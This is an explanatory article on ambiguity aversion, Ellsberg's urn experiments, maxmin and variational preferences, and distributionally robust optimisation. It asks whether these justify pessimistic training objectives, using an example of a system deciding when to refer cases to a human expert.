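# Ambiguity aversion and robust control as reasons for risk-averse training objectives

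## The argument from untrusted probabilities to pessimistic training

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for gambles with known odds over gambles with unknown odds. The distinction goes back at least to the economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight in 1921, and Daniel Ellsberg made the preference famous in 1961 with a thought experiment about urns. In engineering, robust control is the design of controllers that work tolerably well even when the engineer's model of the system is somewhat wrong. Machine learning researchers have drawn on both traditions to justify pessimistic training objectives, which give bad outcomes more weight than their estimated probabilities would.

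The justification for such objectives is that the designer doesn't trust the probabilities. They need a justification because standard decision theory seems to leave no room for them. Once she has assigned a loss to every possible error, the theory tells her to minimise expected loss, which means multiplying each loss by its probability and adding up the results. If some error frightens her, she should assign it a higher loss. Building extra caution into the objective as well would count the same fear twice.

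### Expected cost and double counting

Whether the double-counting objection works depends on how the costs are measured. Dollars lost and hours of downtime don't already reflect anyone's attitude to risk. A firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $100 million can therefore sensibly pay well over $1 million to remove a 1% chance of that loss.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to construct numbers that do include an agent's attitude to risk. If the agent's preferences among gambles with known odds meet a few consistency conditions, each outcome can be assigned a number, called a utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A cost in this sense is a utility with its sign reversed. The most disputed condition, independence, requires that an agent who prefers one gamble to another still does so when both are mixed in the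 same proportion with a third.

The philosophy paper *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016) explains how expected utility theory derives utilities from preferences between gambles. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, the utility of A can be set at 1 and that of C at 0. The utility of B is then the chance of A in the lottery between A and C that she finds exactly as good as getting B for certain. If that chance is 3/4, the utility of B is 3/4. If she would rather have $5 than an even chance of $10 or nothing, the theory can explain this only by a utility function for money that flattens as the amounts grow.

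Suppose a system handles a stream of cases. On each one it can act alone, with a loss of 1,000 if it makes a catastrophic error and 0 otherwise, or send the case to a human expert, with a loss of 2.5. The designer set these losses using von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. She first assigned 0 to a case that goes well and 1,000 to a catastrophe. She then judged that sending a case to the expert was exactly as bad as a known 1 in 400 chance of catastrophe, which gives a loss of 1,000/400 = 2.5.

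So the break-even error rate of 0.0025, or 1 in 400, is her own answer to a question about risk, not a number taken from the theory. If she dreads catastrophes because they are irreversible or because they end up in the newspapers, the rate already reflects that.

Suppose a colleague now makes the objective risk-averse by squaring every cost before averaging. A catastrophe then counts for 1,000,000 and a referral for 6.25. The designer had equated one catastrophe with 400 referrals, but the new objective equates it with 160,000, so the system will call the expert unless its error rate is below 1 in 160,000. If the designer prefers that threshold, she misreported her costs, and she could get the same behaviour by setting the cost of a catastrophe to 400,000 and averaging without squaring. If she doesn't prefer it, the new objective replaces the trade-off she wanted with one she didn't.

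Some people reject this whole picture. Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, stressed that the theory disregards any pleasure or displeasure in gambling itself. The costs therefore include every attitude to risk that the consistency conditions permit, but people may have others. *What is Risk Aversion?* retells Bengt Hansson's story of a professional gambler who refuses to swap his one copy of a beloved book for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst calls him risk-averse, but the gambler replies that he has no use for a second copy. The theory describes him the same way as someone who wants the extra copies but hates to gamble.

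This seems right as a complaint about psychology, but it doesn't answer the double-counting objection. Whichever of the two characters the designer resembles, her 1 in 400 came from a gamble and already reflects her reasons. The philosopher Lara Buchak dissents more radically. According to a review of her book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she denies that ideal rationality is risk-neutral about utility. If Buchak is right, pessimism can be justified without appealing to untrusted probabilities, and the argument from untrusted probabilities is meant for people who think she is wrong.

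The argument from untrusted probabilities also differs from the reason that builders of risk-averse objectives often give. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over only the worst fraction of outcomes, because very safe answers can offset harmful ones in an ordinary average and leave rare but severe harms in place. The scores come from a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers rather than their choices between gambles. The double-counting objection therefore does not fully apply, since CVaR may be correcting for scores that understate severe harm. A defender of expected cost would correct the scores themselves. Both responses concern how bad the harms are and leave the probabilities unquestioned.

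### What the audit says

The designer still needs an error rate. She has an audit of 1,000 cases in which the system acted alone, and the auditors found one catastrophic error.

The simplest way to use the audit is empirical risk minimisation, the standard method in machine learning, which chooses the policy with the lowest average loss on the available data. Given n examples z₁ to zₙ and a loss ℓ(x, z) for using policy x on example z, it chooses the x that minimises (1/n) Σ ℓ(x, zᵢ). Training a neural network to minimise its average loss applies the same method on a larger scale. In the audited cases, acting alone led to a loss of 1,000 once and zero 999 times, an average of 1.0. Sending every case to the expert would have led to a loss of 2.5 each time, so empirical risk minimisation favours acting alone.

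A Bayesian would not take the observed rate at face value, since one error in 1,000 could easily have been none or two. If she starts with a uniform prior, which treats every error rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and updates on the audit, her probability that the next case goes wrong is the number of errors plus one, divided by the number of cases plus two. That is 2/1,002, or just under 0.002, which makes the expected cost of acting alone about 2.0. She would also act, but by a smaller margin. A second error in the audit would have raised her probability to 3/1,002 and her expected cost to about 3.0, and she would have called the expert.

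The expected cost is 1,000 times the error rate. Because this relationship is linear, the answer depends only on the average of her beliefs about the rate, not on how widely they spread around it. Her 2.0 already includes the possibility that the true rate is 0.005 or 0.01, each weighted by how probable she thinks it is after seeing the audit, so it is not enough to object that the rate might be worse than it looks.

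### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

The word "uncertainty" is too coarse to describe what she might have left out. The economists Hansen and Marinacci (2017) distinguish three kinds in *Risk, Ambiguity and Model Misspecification*. Risk is uncertainty within a model, where the outcome is unknown but its probabilities are known. Ambiguity is uncertainty across models, where there are several candidate distributions and the right weights for them are unknown. Misspecification is uncertainty about the models themselves, which may all be flawed in ways nobody has identified.

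If the designer knew that the error rate was exactly 0.001, she would face only risk. If she knew that every case had the same independent chance of error, but not whether that chance was 0.0005 or 0.004 or how much weight to give each value, she would face ambiguity. There may also be no single rate, since errors might cluster or next month's cases might be harder than the audited ones. In that case, every model on her list is wrong, and she faces misspecification.

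Hansen and Sargent (2023) make the same distinction in statistical terms in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*. One can distrust the prior, meaning the weights placed on the possible error rates, or the likelihood, meaning the rule that connects a given error rate to the data. The uniform prior is easy to distrust because it treats an error rate of 90% as no less likely than one of 0.1%, which hardly anyone would believe of a system already in use. Doubt about the likelihood is more fundamental, because choosing a better prior does not address it. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) compare the correct model to the phoenix in a libretto by Metastasio, which everyone says exists though nobody knows where it is.

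By these definitions, "risk-averse" is an odd name for an objective meant to guard against ambiguity or misspecification, but it is still in use.

### The argument

With these pieces in place, the case for pessimistic training has five premises:

1. When the probabilities are trusted, expected cost is the right objective.
2. In machine learning the probabilities are not trusted.
3. A rational agent who does not trust her probabilities may give extra weight to ones that are bad but plausible.
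4. Maxmin or multiplier criteria express that attitude.
5. Risk-averse training objectives apply those criteria to training data.

Except for Buchak and her allies, anyone who accepts the first premise concedes the double-counting objection. The second premise is easy to accept. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the mathematics of worst-case optimisation, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) write that assuming the distribution is known precisely is unrealistic in many practical settings. They add that decisions optimised for one distribution can be sensitive to errors in it, an effect called overfitting in machine learning.

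The third premise needs more support than it may seem to, because the Bayesian has already averaged over her doubts. Its defenders say that a single average leaves something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example from Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, in which a woman may bet on three tennis matches. She knows that the players in the first are evenly matched, because she knows both well. She knows nothing about the players in the second, and in the third she knows that one player is far better, but not which one. Her probability that a given player wins is presumably one half in each match, yet it seems reasonable for her to bet only on the first. In another of its examples, from Adam Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It isn't clear that this evidence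 supports any particular probability that the next thing out is toothpaste.

Kuhn and colleagues offer a different kind of support, citing experiments in which people avoid unknown odds, brain imaging, and rhesus macaques that avoid ambiguous gambles for juice. This is good evidence that ambiguity aversion is widespread, but it does little to support the third premise, that the attitude is rational, since people and monkeys also have many dispositions that nobody would want in a training objective.

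The fourth premise supplies the formulas. In terms of costs, a maxmin agent takes the set of distributions she considers possible and ranks each option by its expected cost under the worst of them. An agent with multiplier preferences starts from one best guess and considers every alternative to it, but penalizes alternatives more the further they are from the guess. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that both are special cases of one criterion. They derive it from axioms about how a decision maker ought to choose, which is the right kind of support for a claim about rationality. The two cases address different doubts, though. The maxmin agent in their paper worries about which of her models is right, not about whether they are all wrong. In the running example, she might put every constant error rate from 0.0005 to 0.004 into her set. Acting alone then has a worst-case expected cost of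 4.0, and she calls the expert, but she still hasn't considered clustered errors.

The last premise extends the argument to machine learning. Kuhn and colleagues describe maxmin expected utility as a theoretical basis for distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a system against the worst distribution in a set. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) calls such models more "honest" than ordinary ones because they account for uncertainty about the distribution. The comparison is a little unfair to Bayesian models, which also account for this uncertainty. A stronger point in DRO's favour is its guarantee that, if the set contains the true distribution, the expected loss in use cannot exceed the worst-case expected loss computed in training.

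Decision theory and training practice can differ on that "if". The decision theorist's set holds the distributions that the agent finds plausible, while the set used in training usually holds whatever lies within some chosen distance of the data. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this construction for language models that learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and warns that the choice of set determines which changes the model is protected against. *TPO* (2026) builds a more elaborate set for the same kind of training, in which the proportions of different groups can vary, as can the prompts within each group and the preferences that people express about them.

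These choices reflect a designer's doubts only if she makes them do so. For example, if her set contains only reweightings of the 1,000 audited cases, it can give more weight to the one recorded catastrophe, but it cannot include a kind of catastrophe that the auditors never saw.

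## Ellsberg's urns and what people choose

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method requires known odds, which the designer does not have for her system's errors. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that an agent whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if she had assigned a probability to every event and then maximised expected utility, even when nobody has told her any odds. An observer could work out her probabilities from the bets she prefers. If the designer accepts Savage's axioms, distrusting her probabilities gives her no reason to depart from expected cost. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described two problems in which many reasonable people refuse to obey the axioms.

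### The two problems

The first problem has two urns, each with 100 balls. The first urn holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and the second holds exactly 50 of each. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn is the colour chosen. Most of the people Ellsberg asked didn't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they preferred to draw from the second urn.

Suppose such a person assigns a probability to drawing red from the first urn. Her first preference means that this probability is below one half. Her second means that the probability of black is also below one half, but the two must add up to one.

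Ellsberg reported that many people stuck with the second urn even when only 49 of its balls were winners, so the preference does more than break ties. Imagining that they had drawn a small sample from the first urn, say two red balls and two black, made some of them a little less reluctant to bet on it, but they still valued that bet well below one on the second urn.

The second problem needs only one urn. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. There are four bets on the colour of a single ball:

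| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People commonly prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. Write r, b and y for the probabilities of red, black and yellow. Then:

- Preferring bet 1 to bet 2 requires r > b.
- Preferring bet 4 to bet 3 requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r.

No probabilities satisfy both conditions. Bets 1 and 4 both have known chances of winning, 1/3 and 2/3 respectively. The chance of winning could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3 for bet 2, and from 1/3 to 1 for bet 3.

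These choices violate the axiom Savage called the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same outcome whenever some event happens, that outcome should not affect the choice between them. Bets 1 and 2 both pay nothing if the ball is yellow, and bets 3 and 4 both pay $100, so only the payoffs on red and black should matter within each pair. On those colors, bet 3 pays the same as bet 1, and bet 4 pays the same as bet 2. Anyone who prefers 1 to 2 should therefore prefer 3 to 4.

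This reasoning is hard to fault, yet people's choices violate it. Etner, Jeleva and Tallon (2009), in *Decision theory under uncertainty*, attribute the violation to how the information is divided. The person knows how many balls are black or yellow in total, but not how many are black. When yellow also pays, the bet on black has known odds and the bet on red no longer does.

Risk aversion doesn't explain these choices. Each bet is either won or lost, with a cost c₀ for losing and a lower cost c₁ for winning. A bet that wins with probability p has an expected cost of c₀ − p(c₀ − c₁), so the bet more likely to win is always better. Changing the curvature of the utility function, or squaring the costs as the designer's colleague did, changes c₀ and c₁ but not that ranking. The CVaR of a single distribution doesn't explain the choices either, because it never favours the bet that is less likely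 to win. Ellsberg pointed out that looking only at the worst outcome also fails to explain them, since the worst outcome of all four bets is $0. People seem to be reacting to the range of possible probabilities, as a maxmin agent would.

Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, by putting his questions to colleagues and acquaintances under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions". The economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson said they would obey the axioms, while Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully and Howard Raiffa did so with a sense of guilt. Ellsberg gave most weight to people who thought the matter over, saw that their choices conflicted with the axioms and still kept them. Savage was one of these people, at least when Ellsberg last tested him. Because they kept their choices after reflection, it is hard to dismiss those choices as careless.

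### How common ambiguity aversion is

Later experimenters, who paid people real money, found that some are ambiguity-averse, some prefer unknown odds (ambiguity-seeking), and some are indifferent (ambiguity-neutral). On average, people are ambiguity-averse when they stand to win something. L'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018), in *Off the charts*, studied almost 3,000 students in 30 countries and found ambiguity aversion for gains in every country.

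The share of individuals who are averse to ambiguity is much less settled. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, asked 142 people at the University of British Columbia to price a bet from each of Ellsberg's two urns, and only 28 gave the same price for both. Charness, Karni and Levin (2013), in *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, found that a large majority of subjects were neutral towards ambiguity. Many of the others made choices that fitted no coherent attitude, and few were ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking.

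Some of this gap probably comes from the methods. Halevy counted people as neutral only if their two prices matched exactly, so a neutral person who set a price a little carelessly would be misclassified. Other methods can hide aversion, because experimenters often ask several questions and pay for one picked at random, which lets an ambiguity-averse person hedge. If she bets on red in one question and on black in another, and a coin decides which question counts, her chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains, so she can behave as though she were neutral. *Randomize at your own Risk*, an experiment designed to detect this hedging, suggests that about half of ambiguity-averse subjects treat their separate choices as a single problem.

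### Losses and long odds

Unlike subjects in the usual experiment, the designer faces a loss, and an unlikely one. Ellsberg had thought about losses early on. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) mentions a version of his three-colour urn in which the $100 prize becomes a $100 loss. In 2011 Ellsberg suggested that experimenters had found so much aversion because they had concentrated on gains of moderate probability.

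Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, tested this with 501 people, each of whom faced only one kind of bet. Everyone received €20 and picked a personal colour. They then chose between two bags of 100 coloured chips. In one bag the chance of the prize or loss was known to be 50% or 10%. In the other, which had up to two or up to ten colours in an unknown mix, it depended on how many chips had the person's own colour. A list of nine more choices varied the odds in the known bag, to find the known chance that each person thought exactly as good as the unknown bag. Kocher and colleagues classed people as neutral if their answers were consistent with indifference at 50% or 10%. The results for pure gains and pure losses were:

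| Bet | Chose the unknown bag, everyone | Classed as neutral | Chose the unknown bag, non-neutral people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win €20, chance 50% | 38.9% | 62.9% | 15.4% |
| Lose €20, chance 50% | 47.9% | 77.5% | 64.7% |
| Win €20, chance 10% | 57.7% | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| Lose €20, chance 10% | 63.0% | 66.7% | 28.0% |

Participants as a whole were ambiguity-averse only in the first row, Ellsberg's own case, and even there the direct-choice result was borderline (p = 0.076). The published version of the study, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2018), describes behavior in the other cases as predominantly ambiguity-neutral or ambiguity-seeking.

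The last row, unlikely losses, is the closest to rare and serious errors, but the majority choice depends on which participants are counted. Of the 73 people who faced this bet, 63% chose the unknown bag. Among the 25 who were not classed as neutral, 72% chose the known one. The table also implies that about four in five of the "neutral" people chose the unknown bag, a large share for people who were supposedly indifferent. Some of them may have slightly preferred ambiguity, since the list's steps of three percentage points were too coarse to detect small preferences.

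The designer's decision would depend on which group she followed. The non-neutral minority typically found the unknown bag as bad as a known 15% chance of losing, 1.5 times the 10% they would get by treating all colours alike. If she raised her own probability of just under 0.002 in the same proportion, her expected loss from letting the system act alone would be about 3.0 instead of 2.0, and she would call the expert at 2.5. The typical answer in the whole group was 9%. Adjusting her probability in that proportion instead would reduce the expected loss to 1.8, and she would let the system act.

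Other studies don't settle which group to follow. The minority's choices fit a fourfold pattern that Kocher and colleagues had expected from earlier work, in which people avoid ambiguity for likely gains and unlikely losses but seek it for unlikely gains and likely losses. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, found the same pattern in two experiments with bets on stock indices, a more natural source of uncertainty than an urn. L'Haridon and colleagues, however, found much weaker aversion for losses than for gains. Kocher and colleagues also offered a bet that resembled a system that usually works, with a 10% chance of losing €10 and a 90% chance of winning €10. In the direct choice, 58% took the unknown bag, but the answers to the list leaned towards aversion.

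All of these "unlikely" losses are also far more likely than the designer's. A 10% chance is about 50 times her estimated error rate, and Kocher's subjects could lose at most the €20 they had just received. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes*, warn that extrapolating to rare events "requires caution". In their Ellsberg-like experiment with very unlikely events, a third of the subjects were close to neutral, while the others gave such events too much weight. People who treat rare catastrophes this way will look cautious about them. It is an odd kind of caution, though, because the subjects gave a rare event more weight on its own than as part of a larger event. Someone who does this might pay more for ten separate tickets on ten rare events than for one ticket covering them all. A trader could sell such a person the ten tickets, buy them back as a bundle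 for less, and repeat.

### Compound lotteries

Suppose someone draws a number from 0 to 10 out of a bag, puts that many red balls into an urn and adds black balls to make ten. The chance of then drawing a red ball is one half, the average over the eleven possible mixtures. This is a compound lottery, in which the first draw decides the odds of the second. Working out the overall probability is called reducing the lottery. The designer did this when she averaged over all the error rates her system might have and got just under 0.002. A person who doesn't reduce compound lotteries may treat that figure differently from a known error rate of the same size.

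Halevy's experiment tested whether such people are also the ones who dislike ambiguity. His subjects priced bets on four urns: Ellsberg's two (scaled down to ten balls each), the urn just described, and one that was equally likely to be all red or all black. Three of the four bets had a chance of exactly one half. To discourage false prices, Halevy then drew a random offer for each bet. The subject sold the bet if the offer was above her price and played it otherwise. The prize per urn was C$2 for 104 subjects and C$20 for the other 38.

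Only 23 people gave the same price for the three urns with known odds, and 22 of them were ambiguity-neutral. Of the 114 who were not neutral, 113 did not price those three urns equally. This seems to count against the third premise. If people avoid the unknown urn because they mishandle compound probabilities, ambiguity aversion may be little more than an arithmetic mistake, and nobody would want to build that mistake into a machine that can do the arithmetic correctly.

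The link may be weaker than these numbers suggest. Both of Halevy's tests used the price of the 50–50 urn, so a person who misjudged that one price would have failed both. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, looked for the same link among 115 students, 75 of them from an elite French engineering school. Most of their ambiguity-neutral subjects failed to reduce compound lotteries. Almost a quarter of those who did reduce them were not neutral about ambiguity, and all of these were engineering students, so an inability to calculate the odds is an unlikely explanation.

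Berger and Bosetti's *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) tested policy makers as well as students. Most subjects reduced compound lotteries correctly when the probabilities were simple and objective, but most were still not neutral about ambiguity. They failed to reduce compound lotteries only when the probabilities were subjective, as the designer's beliefs about her error rate are. So people can be averse to ambiguity even when they reduce compound lotteries correctly, though the aversion often accompanies errors in reducing them.

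A designer can't decide what to put into a training objective from these results alone. A learner that imitated the fourfold pattern would be cautious about unlikely losses but would seek out ambiguity when losses were likely, which hardly anyone would choose on purpose. *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015), a review of the experiments, also reports mixed findings on how the laboratory results relate to behaviour elsewhere. Ellsberg declined to judge whether people who violate Savage's axioms are foolish, though he counted himself among them. Thoughtful people knowingly reject the sure-thing principle, and that is a good reason to re-examine it. But building their attitude into a learner would also require an argument that it serves the person whose costs the learner is supposed to minimise.

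## Deciding with a set of probabilities

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; journal version 1989) gave the maxmin rule a formal foundation. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggested that a person facing Ellsberg's unknown urn has too little information to form one prior, so she judges each bet by the worst case over a set of priors. Others had already proposed sets of priors, but Gilboa and Schmeidler added a list of conditions on a person's choices that hold exactly when she decides in this way, much as Savage had done for expected utility.

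### The two unusual axioms

The theory relies on mixtures of options. A half-and-half mixture works like tossing a fair coin to choose between two options, whatever the state of the world. If costs are measured by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, the mixture's cost in each state is the average of the two options' costs in that state.

Suppose next month's cases will be either all long documents or all short ones, and the designer doesn't know which. She has two systems. System A makes a catastrophic error on 1 in 250 long documents and never on short ones, and system B does the reverse. Her expected costs per case are:

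| Option | Long documents | Short documents |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 | 0 |
| System B | 0 | 4 |
| Expert | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 2 | 2 |
| Coin toss between the expert and B | 1.25 | 3.25 |

Under the axiom of uncertainty aversion, anyone who is indifferent between two options must find any mixture of them at least as good as either one. If the designer is indifferent between A and B, she may therefore strictly prefer to toss a coin between them, because the coin toss has an expected cost of 2 in both states. Someone who minimises expected cost would see no advantage in the coin toss. She would be indifferent between A and B only if she thought the two states equally likely, and then A, B and the coin toss would all have an expected cost of 2.

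The other unusual axiom, certainty independence, replaces full independence. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that full independence implies the sure-thing principle in this framework, so any theory that allows Ellsberg's choices has to weaken full independence. Gilboa and Schmeidler require the ranking of two options to stay the same when both are mixed with a third option only if that third option is equally good in every state.

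Suppose the designer prefers the expert to system A. If she mixes each of them half and half with an option that costs 10 in both states, she must still prefer the mixture that contains the expert, since a cost that is the same in both states can't offset a difference between them. But the axiom lets her prefer a coin toss between A and system B to one between the expert and B, because B does well exactly where A does badly, whereas the expert has no bad state for B to offset.

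A maxmin agent does this if she thinks the probability of long documents is between 1/4 and 3/4. Her worst-case expected loss is 3 for A and 2.5 for the expert, but 2 for a coin toss between A and B and 2.75 for a coin toss between the expert and B.

Gilboa and Schmeidler defended the weaker condition partly by arguing that people can picture a mixture with a constant more easily than a mixture with an arbitrary option. That may well be true, but it hardly bears on what is rational. Their other argument, that full independence ignores hedging, is more serious, although critics dispute whether tossing a coin to choose between options makes anyone safer.

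The remaining conditions are standard. The person can rank all the options consistently, and small enough changes in a mixture don't reverse a strict preference. If one option is at least as good as another in every state, she considers it at least as good overall. She also prefers some options to others.

### The theorem

A person meets all these conditions exactly when there are a utility function and a set C of distributions such that she ranks options by their minimum expected utility over C. In costs, she prefers the option with the lower value of

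max over P in C of E_P[cost],

where E_P is the expected value under the distribution P. The set C is closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary, and convex, meaning that it includes every weighted average of its members. Her choices determine it uniquely.

The proof starts from an option's equivalent, the fixed cost that she finds exactly as bad as the option. Certainty independence implies that adding 10 to the option's cost in every state adds 10 to its equivalent, and that doubling all the costs doubles it. Uncertainty aversion implies that the equivalent of a mixture of two options is never higher than the average of their separate equivalents. A function with these properties is the maximum of a family of expected values, and C is the set of distributions that give those expected values.

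To apply the formula to Ellsberg's three-colour urn, let losing a bet cost 1 and winning cost 0. Red has probability 1/3 in every distribution, and the set can allow black any probability from 0 to 2/3 or only a narrower range:

| Bet wins on | Worst-case cost, black from 0 to 2/3 | Worst-case cost, black from 2/9 to 4/9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: red | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2: black | 1 | 7/9 |
| 3: red or yellow | 2/3 | 4/9 |
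| 4: black or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With either set, she prefers bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3, as Ellsberg's subjects commonly did. Machina and Siniscalchi observe that any range for black produces these preferences if it extends both below and above 1/3. They also note that the widest range, awkwardly, gives bets 1 and 3 the same worst-case cost, even though bet 3 wins whenever bet 1 does and also wins on yellow.

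### Which set?

The theorem guarantees that some set C can represent the choices of anyone who obeys the axioms, but the axioms don't connect that set to evidence. A designer could satisfy them without reading her audit. The axioms allow C to contain a single distribution, in which case the person minimises expected cost. They also allow C to contain every distribution, in which case she considers only the worst possible outcome. Etner and colleagues note that such a person would be indifferent between betting on black in an urn with 99 black balls out of 100 and in an urn with just one.

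Savage's theory has the same gap, since it allows any beliefs that form a probability distribution. The gap matters more here because the usual way of filling it, updating a prior on the data, gives a single distribution for the next case. The designer needs another rule to derive a set of distributions from her audit.

A common choice is a statistical confidence bound. The one-sided 95% upper bound here is about 0.0047, because at that true error rate an audit of 1,000 cases would turn up one error or none only 5% of the time. If her set contains every constant error rate from 0 to 0.0047, the worst-case expected cost of letting the system act is 4.7. That is above 2.5, so she calls the expert.

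Gilboa and Schmeidler's argument gives no reason to choose 95%, which is a convention from statistics. In this case she would make the same decision with any confidence level above about 71%, where the bound falls to 0.0025. Someone who wanted to let the system act could choose a 70% bound and still satisfy every axiom.

Ellsberg proposed a milder rule in 1961, which Machina and Siniscalchi show to be a special case of maxmin. It gives weight ρ to the expected value under a person's best estimate and 1 − ρ to the worst expected value among the distributions she still finds reasonable, where ρ measures her confidence in the estimate. The designer's expected loss is 2.0 under her best estimate and 4.7 in the worst case. She again has to choose ρ herself, and she would let the system act only if ρ were above roughly 0.8.

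### Least favourable priors

The statistician Abraham Wald recommended worst-case rules well before Ellsberg, for problems in which the experimenter has no prior or doesn't know it. His work also shows that such rules are closer to minimizing expected loss than they appear.

For any prior over the distributions in the set, some policy has the lowest expected cost. The least favourable prior makes this lowest cost as high as possible. Under fairly general conditions, the policy with the best worst case also minimises expected cost under the least favourable prior. Someone who follows the worst-case rule therefore acts as if a single pessimistic probability distribution were true.

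Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University state a simple case of the connection. Suppose a policy minimises average expected cost under some prior over the set of distributions, and its expected cost under each distribution in the set is no higher than that average. Then no policy has a lower worst-case expected cost. If one did, its expected cost would be below that average under every distribution, so its own average under the prior would also be lower, and the original policy would not have been the best one for that prior.

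In the running example, a designer who minimised expected cost and was certain that the error rate was 0.0047 would call the expert. With the two systems, the least favourable prior is less pessimistic. If the chance of long documents is q, the expected cost is 4q for system A and 4(1 − q) for system B. The lowest available expected cost is highest at q = 1/2, where A, B and a coin toss between them all cost 2, and the maxmin designer chooses the coin toss.

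If she isn't allowed to randomise, the option with the best worst case may not be the best choice for any value of q. Choosing among A, B and the expert, she would pick the expert, whose worst-case expected loss is 2.5, compared with 3 for each system. But the expert has a lower expected loss than A only if q is above 5/8, and a lower one than B only if q is below 3/8, so no value of q makes him the best choice.

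Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes that a follower of Wald may have preferences that conflict with expected utility but always chooses as if she were maximising it. This does not contradict Ellsberg's results, because his subjects chose from two separate pairs of bets. Preferring bet 1 to bet 2 makes sense if the urn has no black balls, and preferring bet 4 to bet 3 makes sense if all 60 unknown balls are black, but no probabilities can explain both choices together.

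*Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2020) finds a similar contrast in financial markets. An ambiguity-averse investor who knows an asset's price when she trades may refuse to trade over a wide interval of prices, which no expected utility maximiser would do. If she must instead place limit orders, which commit her in advance to the prices at which she will trade, her behaviour is indistinguishable from that of an expected utility maximiser.

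Training a system is like placing limit orders, because the designer commits in advance to what the system will do in each kind of case. If she can also randomise, a worst-case objective will usually give her a policy that also minimises expected loss under some distribution. The double-counting objection then applies in a new form, because she could have asked whether she believed that distribution.

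The least favourable prior is often one the decision-maker would not believe. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Minimax Procedures* derives this prior for estimating an unknown rate from n cases under squared-error loss. The worst-case rule estimates the rate as (S + √n/2)/(n + √n), where S is the number of errors. For one error in 1,000 cases, the estimate is about 1.6%, or sixteen times the observed rate. Someone minimising expected loss would give the same estimate if she had already seen about 16 errors and 16 successes before the audit. The prior concentrates around one half because rates near one half are the hardest to estimate, but nobody would expect a working system to fail about half the time. In large samples, the observed rate has a smaller expected squared error than the worst-case estimate unless the true rate is exactly one half.

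### Penalties instead of a boundary

A set of distributions has a hard edge. With the 95% bound, an error rate of 0.0046 counts as fully as one of 0.002, while 0.0048 doesn't count at all. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, replaced the edge with a gradual penalty. A person with variational preferences ranks options by

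max over all P of { E_P[cost] − c(P) },

where the penalty c(P) is convex and never negative, with a minimum of zero. She still looks for the worst distribution, but a distribution with a large penalty has to make the option look much more costly before it affects her. Maxmin is the special case in which c is zero inside a set and infinite outside it. Making c proportional to relative entropy from a reference distribution gives multiplier preferences.

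Suppose the designer assigns each error rate p a penalty of ¼(1,000p − 2)², which is zero at 0.002, close to her Bayesian estimate. The expected cost of acting alone minus the penalty is then highest at p = 0.004, where the expected cost is 4.0 and the penalty is 1.0. The criterion is therefore 3.0, and she calls the expert. If she trusted her estimate more and multiplied the penalty by four, the criterion would fall to 2.25 and she would let the system act.

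Gradual penalties require a further weakening of independence. Maccheroni and colleagues keep the condition that, when two options are mixed with the same constant in the same proportion, replacing that constant with another doesn't change their ranking. They drop the condition that changing the proportion doesn't change the ranking either. In the designer's problem, suppose that only one case in ten will go ahead and the others will be cancelled at no cost. The expert now costs 0.25 on average. For acting alone, the worst rate after the penalty is 0.0022, and the criterion comes to 0.21. She therefore lets the system act, although she would have called the expert if every case had gone ahead. A maxmin designer would call the expert either way, because her worst case falls from 4.7 to 0.47 while the expert's average cost falls to 0.25.

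This may not be an improvement. A person might reasonably worry less about bad probabilities when less is at stake, much as people accept small gambles more readily than large ones. Machina and Siniscalchi say that the weaker axiom permits such reversals, but not that the reversals are reasonable. The designer's job is also harder, because she has to put a number on the implausibility of every distribution, in the same units as her costs.

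### Averaging over the distributions

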